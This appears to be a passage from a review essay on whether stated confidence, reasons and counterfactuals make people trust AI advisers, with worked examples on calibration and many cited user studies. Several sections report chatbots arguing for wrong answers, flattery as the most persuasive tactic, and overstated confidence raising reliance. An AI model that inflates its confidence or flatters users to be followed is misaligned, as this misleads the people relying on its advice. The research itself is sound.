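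People trusted the AI about as much when it had saved the schedule by catching errors as when there had been no errors to catch. Kim and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The AI was never wrong, so people had little to judge it by, and its corrections may have looked like routine checks instead of judgements. It also didn't indicate how confident it was.

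## Does stated confidence raise trust, and does its accuracy matter?

Dorsch and Moll also want an adviser to state its confidence, because they think this makes it seem trustworthy. People might respond to stated confidence whether or not it matches the adviser's accuracy, in which case a designer could win their trust by displaying higher percentages. If they respond only when the two match, only accurate percentages would work.

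### Two navigators with the same record

An adviser can be calibrated, which means its confidence matches its accuracy. It can also discriminate well, by being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

An adviser can be calibrated without discriminating at all. Suppose two navigators, Ana and Ben, each choose the right path at 70% of crossroads. Ana always says she is 70% confident. Ben says 90% at half of the crossroads, where he is right 90% of the time, and 50% at the rest, where he is right half the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben discriminates between choices that are more and less likely to be right.

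A local who picks the right path 65% of the time gets more help from Ben. Ana's recommendations all look alike, so the local does best to follow every one and is right 70% of the time. With Ben, the local can follow when he says 90% and ignore him when he says 50%:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 65% = 77.5%

This gain requires the local to be good at the crossroads that Ben finds hard. If the local is only 50% accurate there, their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, no better than following Ana. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people and the model similarly found the same cases hard when their participants saw the model's confidence but became no more accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) instead explains that result by people's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. But the local can't tell Ben's right and wrong answers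 apart in this way either, and still gains accuracy when good at the crossroads Ben finds hard.

Good discrimination can make up for lower accuracy. A third navigator, Cara, is right 80% of the time at half of the crossroads and 50% of the time at the other half, and she states this confidence at each one. Her overall accuracy is 65%, the same as the local's and lower than Ana's. Yet a local who follows her only when she says 80% is right 72.5% of the time, compared with 70% for following Ana. Psychologists call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", and *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* works out the general conditions under which it makes up for lower accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that people make better decisions when an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

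Calibration matters because people compare an adviser's confidence with their own. Suppose Ben starts to exaggerate, saying 95% where he used to say 90% and 75% where he used to say 50%. His confidence still separates his more reliable answers from his less reliable ones as well as before, so a local who has learned that his "75%" means 50% can still be right 77.5% of the time. But a local who takes him at his word will always follow him, since even 75% is higher than the local's own 65%, and will be right only 70% of the time.

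Researchers measure the two qualities separately. For calibration, they sort answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the answers. Ben's calibration error is 0 when he is honest and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 15 percentage points when he exaggerates.

For discrimination, they ask how often a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, usually counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Over 100 crossroads, Ben is right 70 times (45 at high confidence and 25 at low) and wrong 30 times (5 at high and 25 at low). That makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, and 850 are ties, so Ben scores

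(1,125 + 425) / 2,100 = 0.74.

Ana scores 0.5. Ben is a fairly realistic adviser, since *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts most scores for language models on factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85.

### Confidence as a sign of competence

*Trust, Confidence, and Expertise in a Judge-Advisor System* (Sniezek and Van Swol, 2001) found that people trusted confident advisers more and were more likely to follow their advice. When people know little else about an adviser, they treat confidence as a sign of competence, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

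It is often sensible to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants made judgements about moving dots and were more accurate when they felt more confident. But this rule can fail among experts. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found no consistent relationship between clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions.

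People can also use each other's confidence to reach better decisions together. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people judged which of two brief displays contained an odd pattern, then settled their disagreements together. The results best fitted a model in which partners told each other how confident they were and weighed their opinions accordingly. Pooling their judgements helped when the partners were about equally good at the task, but hurt when one was much better. Later research found that pairs gained more from working together when their members discriminated well.

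These pairs could benefit without feedback on their answers. But both partners wanted the right answer and had no reason to bluff, unlike an adviser who wants to be followed.

### Do people punish a bluff?

Tenney and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses in a trial. One witness was confident about everything. Another was confident about the main testimony but unsure about a minor detail. At first, people found the witness who was sure of everything more credible. When they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about the detail, they found the witness who had been unsure about it more credible.

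Calibrated advisers have an advantage when people can see advisers' mistakes. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), people who found out how accurate their advisers had been gave low ratings to those who had been confident and wrong. When that information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's record, which made them less likely to discover when the confidence was unjustified.

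In *Confidence as an Expression of Commitment*, Vullioud and colleagues (2017) compare a confident statement to a promise, because the speaker's reputation will suffer if it turns out to be wrong. Bluffing should therefore put a human adviser's reputation at risk. In their experiments, advisers whose advice proved wrong lost more trust when people had accepted it because of the adviser's confidence than when they had accepted it for other reasons.

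This gives people a reason to believe a confident colleague. That reason doesn't fully apply to an AI system, because nobody can hold the system itself responsible. Its developers may lose customers if it is often wrong, but that is a much weaker check on any particular claim to be 90% confident.

A single mistake can also be a poor reason to withdraw trust. If Ben says he is 90% sure at each crossroads, he should be wrong at about one in ten, so one error doesn't make him a bluffer. In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) ask whether a speaker's confidence should match the evidence rather than the outcome. By that standard, a navigator with an excellent map and a recent weather report can be wrong without being overconfident.

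### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

The future is often uncertain, so honest advisers may seem to be at a disadvantage if people like confidence. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, a set of 11 studies in which more than 4,800 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated the advice or chose between advisers.

Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a probability or a range of outcomes, or for calling one outcome more likely than another. When participants had to choose, they tended to prefer an adviser who gave uncertain advice to one who gave certain advice.

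The navigator can therefore admit uncertainty without seeming incompetent by expressing doubt about the path ("There's a 60% chance that the north path is clear") rather than self-doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe the north path?"). Dorsch and Moll's template uses percentages and avoids the word "I", so its wording is of the first, safer kind.

### Overstating confidence by ten points

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, came closest to testing confidence against calibration directly. Their participants judged whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. After choosing, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and could change their own answer.

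The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Participants worked through ten practice photos, rated their trust in the AI, and then worked through 30 more. In the first experiment, nobody learned which answers were right.

In a second experiment, another 126 people did the same task with help. Before the practice round, they read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned whether each of their practice answers was right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the round.

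| AI's average stated confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy | Trust in its overall capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No help* | | | |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 4.9 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 5.2 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 5.2 |
| *With help* | | | |
| 60% (too low) | 45% | 7.0 points | 4.3 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 59% | 12.5 points | 4.9 |
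| 80% (too high) | 46% | 8.0 points | 4.2 |

When people had no help, higher confidence scores made them follow the AI much more often but did not make them trust it significantly more. One reason may be that each person saw only one AI, and someone who has seen only scores around 60% may not think of them as low.

Calibration also didn't increase trust in the AI, because most people couldn't tell whether it was well calibrated. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right.

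Yet calibration clearly helped them. The gain of 11.9 points would take someone from 65% to about 77%, which is better than the AI did alone. People shown percentages ten points too high or too low gained only a little over half as much. Stated confidence can therefore improve decisions without making the adviser seem more trustworthy.

With help, about three quarters of the people with a badly calibrated AI recognised the problem, and they trusted it less than other people trusted the calibrated one. This supports the idea that calibrated confidence earns trust, but only once people know the confidence is calibrated. However, the calibrated AI was rated no higher than in the first experiment, while the badly calibrated ones were rated lower.

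People also overreacted by trusting the AI's *predictions* less, although these were as accurate as the calibrated AI's. They followed the overconfident AI's advice far less often, when they could have subtracted ten points from its confidence scores and kept using it. Their accuracy improved about as much as it did without help. Li and colleagues suggest that overconfidence can look like arrogance, and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

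The warning may have contributed. It gave the example of an AI that states 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The experiment gave people the warning and the feedback together, so it can't separate their effects.

### What people infer from a chatbot's wording

Chatbots often don't state their confidence as a percentage, so people have to judge an answer by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. The study then compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers.

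The models' internal probabilities discriminated fairly well between right and wrong answers, with scores from 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The models held useful information about which answers to doubt, and little of it reached the reader. (These were older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.)

People also overestimated how accurate the answers were. This result is a little less worrying because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models were right on only 50 to 63% of the questions, so people who expected them to do as well as usual would have been too optimistic.

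In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with phrases like "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with the stated confidence for all three models. People were also more confident after a long explanation than a short one, and least confident after a bare statement of about nine words. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54, against 0.57 for the bare statements). This is further evidence that reasons can raise trust without helping people judge the advice.

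Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Wording that matches the model's confidence can therefore help people know when to doubt an answer, even if they have no record to check it against.

It did not help participants answer the questions. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an adviser is probably wrong is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the right answer and can't look it up.

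### One sentence of certainty

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a language model's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, along with its reasoning. Half of the time, the reasoning contained a mistake. It ended with a sentence expressing certainty ("I am confident in my reasoning"), a sentence expressing doubt ("I am not fully sure about my thinking process") or neither. Each person saw every combination once, so the stated confidence gave no information about whether the reasoning was sound.

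| | Certain | No statement | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Accepted the answer | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |

Compared with saying nothing about confidence, claiming certainty raised trust in the AI and admitting doubt lowered it. Acceptance was 12 percentage points higher with certainty than with doubt, though either statement could have been added to any answer. Whether the reasoning was correct had a smaller effect of 8 points, with people accepting the answer 94% of the time when it was correct and 86% when it wasn't.

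People saw confident and unsure versions within a few minutes of each other, which may have made the difference more noticeable than in ordinary use. Many also said they valued statements of uncertainty because these helped them decide how far to trust the AI. This is compatible with their lower ratings of the unsure versions, since people can find such statements useful and still think less of the AI that makes them.

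Together, these results and the experiment on city photos fit Gaertig and Simmons's distinction. An AI that expressed doubt about its own thinking lost trust, while an AI that gave lower percentages did not lose a significant amount. The experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would show people the same answers with either "I'm not sure" or "60%".

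### Confidence that nobody stated

An AI that says nothing about its confidence may still seem confident. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments on how people judge the confidence of others. In the first, 113 participants watched a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then guessed how confident each had been on a scale from 0 to 100.

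The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the person and the robot were equally accurate and equally fast. Participants still rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. The gap remained when the researchers replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm" and when the task was to say which of two countries had more people. It disappeared overall when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

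Participants also rated the robot as more competent and trustworthy, and those who thought an agent was more confident tended to trust it more. In a separate experiment, people changed their answers more often on an algorithm's advice than on another person's.

The last experiment shows that people's view of how good an algorithm is can affect how confident they think it is. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both then made more choices with equal accuracy, and participants judged the previously better one to be more confident. A correlation between confidence and trust may therefore partly reflect a belief that machines are good at this sort of task, and not only an effect of seeming confident.

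Participants also took faster choices as a sign of greater confidence. But NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* reports that in an experiment with 240 people, a short delay made a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful and useful. People might see a quick answer as confident when the task is to spot a pattern, but as careless when the task is to give advice.

For Dorsch and Moll, this means that a stated percentage often replaces a guess that was too high. Adding honest confidence scores to an AI system may lower people's trust in it, which could be an improvement.

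### Marking the doubtful words

Some designers show uncertainty inside the answer by marking the parts most likely to be wrong. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) coloured every phrase of an answer by how factual it seemed. People preferred and trusted this design, and said it made the answer easier to check than plain text did.

People can find an answer easier to check without catching more of its mistakes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared uncertainty cues at different levels of detail and found that cues on individual words made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting errors. People seem to have relied on the cues instead of checking for themselves. If so, they may assume unmarked words are correct and miss the mistakes that the system didn't mark.

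### The local's own confidence

To use Ben's percentages well, the local has to know that their own accuracy is about 65%. People are often bad at judging their own accuracy. Someone who is right 65% of the time but feels 95% sure will ignore Ben even when he says 90%.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found something similar in an online fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, not because they had a low opinion of the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide alone when it was confident and to leave uncertain cases to people, who would still see its prediction. The local should treat Ben in roughly the same way.

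Helping people judge their own accuracy can improve how they use an AI's advice. Ma and colleagues tried several methods and found two that brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy: having them consider why they might be wrong, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. In a later experiment, people with better-calibrated confidence performed better with an AI and rejected less of its good advice, but they followed its bad advice just as often.

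The AI's confidence can also distort people's confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigated whether people's confidence in their own judgements moves towards the confidence an AI expresses. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), it does, and the effect continues after the AI has gone. Feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it. Working with an overconfident AI may therefore leave people overconfident in their own judgements.

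### What it takes to recognise calibrated confidence

The evidence that confidence raises trust, whether or not it is calibrated, is stronger than the evidence that *calibrated* confidence does. People followed an AI more often when it stated higher percentages, even though its accuracy had not changed, and an empty statement of certainty raised ratings and reliance. Calibrated confidence raises trust only when people can find out how accurate the adviser is. The witnesses and human advisers benefited from being calibrated after their mistakes came to light, and the AI in the photo experiment gained an advantage over its rivals after people learned about the rivals' faults.

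People who fail to reward calibration may value it but be unable to see it, because nobody can tell from a single "80%" whether a partner is well calibrated. Dorsch and Moll's premise that people trust partners who reason well may therefore still hold, but stating a percentage is not enough to show good reasoning.

People need feedback on an adviser's past answers to judge whether its stated confidence is accurate, and how much feedback they need depends on how high that confidence is. One wrong path is enough to discredit a navigator who claimed certainty. A navigator who claims 80% confidence but is right only 70% of the time is much harder to catch. Over ten crossroads, this navigator would typically be right seven times, but one who really is right 80% of the time would also be right seven times or fewer in about a third of such sets.

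If p is an adviser's true accuracy and n is the number of answers with known results, chance alone will usually keep the observed accuracy within about

2 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of p. For p = 0.7, this margin is 29 percentage points after ten answers. It shrinks to 10 points only after about 84. The ten practice photos could hardly have revealed a ten-point exaggeration, so the written warning probably did most of the work in Li and colleagues' second experiment.

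Discrimination can be easier to notice. Ben is right at about nine out of ten crossroads when he says 90% and about five out of ten when he says 50%, so a local who tallies the two separately would probably see the difference after 20 crossroads. Overall scores would not show it, because Ben's and Ana's would be the same.

Few users will keep such records, but a system's designers could keep them instead. Next to a confidence of 80%, the system might show that 143 of its last 200 recommendations at this level, or about 72%, were right. Lee and colleagues likewise propose that an AI system should report how well its confidence has separated its right answers from its wrong ones, though they have not yet tested whether people would understand or use this information. The record would also have to come from someone with no interest in making the system look good.

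For some decisions, a complete record of a system's accuracy can't exist. If a social worker removes a child from home on a system's advice, nobody will learn whether the child would have been safe there. The system could be wrong about such cases for years, while stating 90% confidence, without anyone finding out.

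## What else explains trust, and how do the three compare with it?

Dorsch and Moll consider three rivals to their own explanation of why reasons, counterfactuals and stated confidence might raise trust. On these theories, people trust a system because they know how it works, because they know when it makes mistakes, or because they treat it as human. People may also trust an adviser for things that have little to do with how it explains itself, such as a good record or advice that sounds right.

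### Knowing how a system works

According to the first theory, people need a mental model of a system before they will trust it, and a good mental model explains how the system produces its outputs. Dorsch and Moll object that such explanations suit developers better than ordinary users, and that people routinely trust machines they don't understand. They also argue that the theory can't explain why confidence scores, counterfactuals and similar cases succeed, because none of these reveals the system's inner workings.

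This last objection depends on a narrow reading of "how it works". Dorsch and Moll note that supporters of the theory judge an explanation by how well it helps people predict the system's outputs. A counterfactual can do that without revealing any mechanism. If the local learns that the navigator would take the ridge whenever the river was above 50 centimetres, he or she knows something about how the navigator decides, though nothing about the software. Le and colleagues' participants answered more questions about the model correctly after seeing counterfactuals and trusted it more, as the theory would predict.

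The objection that people trust machines they don't understand shows only that trust doesn't *require* a mental model. It counts equally against the idea that trust requires reasons, since most drivers trust their GPS without ever asking it for any. If Dorsch and Moll's theory describes only one route to trust, the mental-model theory should be read the same way.

### Knowing when it makes mistakes

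The second theory uses the idea of an error boundary, which Dorsch and Moll take from work by Bansal and colleagues. The error boundary of a model h is a function f that labels the model's output h(x) for each case x as right or wrong:

f: (x, h(x)) → {true, false}

Dorsch and Moll argue that a confidence score doesn't give users this boundary, because it doesn't show what causes the errors and because users would have to notice when the score was too high or too low.

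But the theory is about when a system errs, not why. Nobody can know f exactly beforehand without already knowing the right answers. A calibrated score for each case is the next best thing, because it gives the probability that f is true. Ben makes 30 mistakes at 100 crossroads, 25 of them where he says he is 50% confident, so the local can use his scores to predict where most of them will occur. Ana's scores don't help with this because they are always 70%.

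The theory can therefore explain why confidence scores work. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that seeing the score made people switch more often, mainly when the model was more than 80% confident.

Dorsch and Moll's objection is more convincing when applied to counterfactuals. In their example, a model refuses a loan to someone who earns $50,000 but would have approved it if they earned $60,000. The counterfactual tells the person something about the line between approval and refusal, but not whether the refusal was a mistake.

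The theory has another weakness, which Dorsch and Moll don't mention. Learning when a system errs should bring people's trust closer to what the system deserves, which may mean trusting it less. Participants in Lee and Chew's study trusted a poor AI less when they saw its counterfactuals. The theory may therefore explain appropriate reliance better than it explains perceived trust.

### Treating it as human

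The third theory holds that people trust human behaviour when they can see the reasons for it, and that they treat AI systems as though they were human. Dorsch and Moll reject it on ethical grounds, not for lack of evidence. They worry about the risk of exploiting people's bias towards their own kind, and that users would credit machines with qualities the machines lack.

The two theories are nearly the same argument. Both start from how people earn trust by explaining themselves, and both extend this to machines by supposing that someone treats the machine as though it were more than a tool. In the rival theory, the *user* treats it as human, whereas in Dorsch and Moll's, the *designer* treats it as a partner while knowing that it is a tool.

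The ethical worry is about what the user believes, so a fiction that only the designer knows about can't remove it. A social worker who reads a fluent recommendation with a reason, a what-if and a confidence level can't see the "quasi". The fiction could still lead to helpful design choices, such as naming the person responsible for the decision. But a designer could adopt the whole approach and still produce something that users take for a colleague. One test would be to ask users who is to blame when the system gets a case wrong.

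### Reasons, what-ifs and percentages side by side

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, came close to comparing Dorsch and Moll's three parts directly. They gave 286 people commonsense questions about imaginary characters, with suggested answers from a virtual agent that was right on 9 of the 14 main questions. One group saw no explanation, and each of the others saw one of seven kinds. Three of these resemble the parts of the hypothesis:

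- a sentence naming the most relevant fact
- a description of the second-likeliest answer and what would have to change for it to be chosen
- a probability for each possible answer

Average trust was 63.5 with the reason, 64.7 with the counterfactual and 61.3 with the probabilities, compared with 63.1 with no explanation. None of the eight groups trusted the agent or followed its advice significantly more than any other.

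The groups had only about 36 people each, so the study could have missed a real difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Its design may also have hidden some effects. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which may have mattered more to them than any explanation, and the instructions described each suggestion as coming from a different agent.

The explanations did differ in how well people thought they explained the agent. Counterfactuals scored 0.70 standard deviations higher than no explanation, while probabilities scored lower than every other kind of explanation. Across all participants, people who gave higher scores also trusted the agent more (a correlation of 0.56).

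Silva and colleagues take this correlation to confirm that an explainable agent is more trustworthy, but it could also arise because some people rate everything highly. If better explanations caused trust as strongly as the correlation suggests, the counterfactuals should have raised trust by about 0.56 × 0.70 = 0.39 standard deviations. The actual difference was 0.14, although the study was too small to rule out 0.39. The correlation that Atf and Lewis found across 90 studies may have a similar weakness wherever the same people rated both explainability and trust.

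Other comparisons suggest that the content of an explanation matters more than its type. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations citing specific evidence in a quiz question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

Written explanations can also persuade people whether or not the AI is right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared written explanations with bar charts, highlighted text and no explanation. People with no previous experience of AI who read written explanations switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong.

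Earlier studies, such as Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), also compared types of explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which cites that study, argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone.

### Promising an explanation

People may trust a system more just because an explanation is available. Ashoori and Weisz (*In AI We Trust?*, 2019) gave 320 people descriptions of an AI system that would decide, or help someone decide, a prison sentence or a meal plan. The descriptions independently varied seven features with two options each, making 128 versions.

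People rated the process as about 0.4 standard deviations more trustworthy when they read that anyone examining the model could understand its decisions. A description of how developers had trained and tested the model made a slightly larger difference, of about 0.6, and so did having a meal plan at stake instead of a prison sentence. Information about the model's confidence made a difference of only about 0.1, which could have been due to chance.

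Confidence information helped a little when the AI made the decision alone, but made almost no difference when a person had the final say, which is the situation Dorsch and Moll's hypothesis covers. In their written comments, however, participants strongly favoured having the information.

These participants read that a confidence score would be available but never saw one, so they didn't know whether it would be 55% or 95%. People seem to respond more to an actual level of confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the AI's certainty was high for some claims and low for others. The AI's certainty accounted for 12% of the variation in participants' confidence in their own decisions, after setting aside the other factors. Whether the AI was right accounted for 3%, and the kind of explanation had no detectable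 effect.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) appears to describe the same experiment. People who trusted the AI more also followed its advice more often, but trust explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

### The missing experiment

To find out what reasons, counterfactuals and stated confidence each contribute to trust, researchers would have to vary them independently. That would take eight versions of an adviser (2 × 2 × 2), from a bare recommendation to Dorsch and Moll's full template. No published experiment seems to have done this. Silva and colleagues gave each group only one kind of explanation. Ashoori and Weisz combined confidence with something close to reasons, but didn't include counterfactuals.

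It therefore isn't clear whether the full template produces more trust than its best single part. The parts might strengthen one another, or one might make the other two redundant. Testing this would need a large study. About 350 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations for each part, but detecting whether one part changes the effect of another by that amount would take about four times as many.

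### Accuracy or an explanation?

Surveys about medical AI have asked people to trade explanations against other benefits. In a conjoint survey, people choose between imaginary systems that differ in several features, and researchers work out how much value (u) people give to each version of a feature. A feature's relative importance is the gap between its best and worst versions, as a share of the gaps for all the features:

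importance = (u_best − u_worst) / sum of all such gaps

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes two studies that seem to conflict. In a conjoint survey about dermatology, patients gave more weight to explainability (26.6%) than to accuracy (20.6%). But when members of a UK citizens' jury had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86 to 92% chose accuracy for healthcare. They preferred explanations for uses such as criminal justice.

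The formula suggests one way such results could differ even if people's values are the same. Suppose that an explanation is worth 2 units to patients and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.2. If a survey offers systems with 90% or 95% accuracy, the difference in accuracy is worth 1 unit, so explanations get 2/3 of the importance. If it offers 75% or 95%, the difference is worth 4 units, and explanations get only 1/3. A statement that patients value explanations more than accuracy therefore means little unless it includes the accuracy levels on offer.

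*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports a survey about hospital AI in Singapore. The most important feature to respondents was who would be responsible for treatment decisions (31.5%), and they preferred this to be the doctor. The second most important was whether the AI's suggestions could be explained like a doctor's (27.7%). This supports Dorsch and Moll's emphasis on reasons, but respondents cared more about responsibility, which a quasi-partner can't take.

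### A record of being right

An adviser's record can affect reliance far more than its explanations do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, a chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers then tested whether it could persuade the participant in the fifth.

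When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed helpful chatbots 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, unhelpful chatbots persuaded people 48% of the time and helpful ones 38%, but the researchers concluded the two were equally persuasive.

This is a problem for the premise that people trust partners who reason *well*. Both kinds of chatbot argued for their answers and could respond to objections, but only the helpful one argued for the truth. People apparently couldn't tell the difference from the arguments alone.

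The gap of 46 percentage points is larger than the effect of the explanation tools in He and colleagues' loan study, which raised switching by about 26 points. But that gap is between an adviser that had always been right and one that had always been wrong, and real advisers seldom differ that much. A good record also preserved trust more than it built it, since people relied heavily on the chatbot from the start and relied on it less only when they saw it make mistakes.

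The study gives Dorsch and Moll some support, because conversations persuaded people much more than hints that only named an answer. But a good record didn't help the conversations significantly more than it helped the hints. People can learn that an adviser is usually right without hearing any reasons.

In another of the experiments, people followed chatbots more often than human advisers (83% against 65%), and a good record helped the chatbots more. This doesn't fit the idea that people favour other humans, although the chatbots may have been better at arguing. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

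### Advice that sounds right

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) attributed the same advice to different sources. They showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT gave someone health advice. The advice was always accurate, but half of the participants saw advice that went against common expectations. For example, the expected advice for someone with chest discomfort was to seek emergency care, while the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

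People rated the human nurse's advice as more credible (3.53 out of 5) than the AI nurse's (3.13) or ChatGPT's (3.21). The AI nurse's medical label and training didn't make it seem more credible than an ordinary chatbot. Expected advice scored 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12, so whether the advice was expected mattered about as much as its source, and it mattered more when people judged whether the patient should follow the advice.

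The gap between expected and surprising advice was more than twice as large for chest pain as for a question about diet. Landrum and colleagues had predicted that high stakes would make people more wary of surprising advice, though they had not preregistered this prediction. But the expected advice about chest pain was also safer, so people may have been sensibly considering what would happen if the adviser was wrong.

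Each study used its own rating scale, but dividing the differences by the spread of the ratings gives a rough comparison.

| What changed | Study | Change in rating (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of how developers trained and tested the model | Ashoori and Weisz | 0.6 |
| Model whose decisions people can understand | Ashoori and Weisz | 0.4 |
| Human nurse instead of AI nurse | Landrum and colleagues | 0.4 |
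| Expected instead of surprising advice | Landrum and colleagues | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual added | Silva and colleagues | 0.1 (not significant) |
| Confidence information available | Ashoori and Weisz | 0.1 (not significant) |
| Reason added | Silva and colleagues | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Probabilities added | Silva and colleagues | −0.2 (not significant) |

Participants in these studies rated different things (a decision process, a piece of advice and an agent), and Silva and colleagues' figures are the least precise. Even so, based on these studies, who gives the advice and whether it sounds right seem to matter at least as much as reasons, counterfactuals and stated confidence.

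Reasons might help most when advice is surprising. In *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026), Landrum suggests that an AI should explain such advice, especially when the stakes are high. Landrum also wonders whether the content of the explanation would matter, given Ellen Langer's 1978 experiment in which people let someone jump the queue for a photocopier after hearing an empty reason. The content must matter at some point, since the absurd reasons in Landes and colleagues' study made advice backfire. Researchers could test this by giving people the same surprising advice with a good reason, an empty one or none.

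### Honesty and goodwill

Trust in a person usually involves more than a belief in their competence. A common model in psychology adds benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) found that people's ratings of AI's benevolence and integrity formed one group and their ratings of its competence formed another.

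Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, tested whether an AI could gain trust by showing integrity. For each of 15 food photos, 160 people estimated the calories, saw an AI's estimate, and chose which to use. They also rated their trust from 0 to 100. A control group saw the ordinary version of the AI. The other versions emphasised honesty about uncertainty, openness about how the AI reached its answer, or fairness, which meant pointing out possible biases in its data.

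Whether the AI was right affected trust the most. When its previous answer had been wrong, trust was about 17 points higher after a correct answer than after another wrong one. Trust in the honest version was about 8 points higher than in the ordinary one after a wrong answer, but only about 3 points higher after a correct one, so honesty mainly reduced the effect of mistakes. Openness about the process made almost no difference to trust. This counts somewhat against the theory that people trust what they understand, although some participants found the open version hard to follow.

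Pointing out biases didn't significantly raise trust, but it made trust more appropriate. People believed in and chose the better estimate, theirs or the AI's, 55% of the time when biases were pointed out, compared with 42% with the ordinary version. This fits the theory about knowing when a system errs, at least as an explanation of appropriate reliance.

The honest version also shows how easily a designer could make a system seem trustworthy without making it so. It gave people useful information about uncertainty, but it also told them that it cared about honesty, which any system could do. The experiment can't show whether people responded to the information or to the claim.

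### Who else could they ask?

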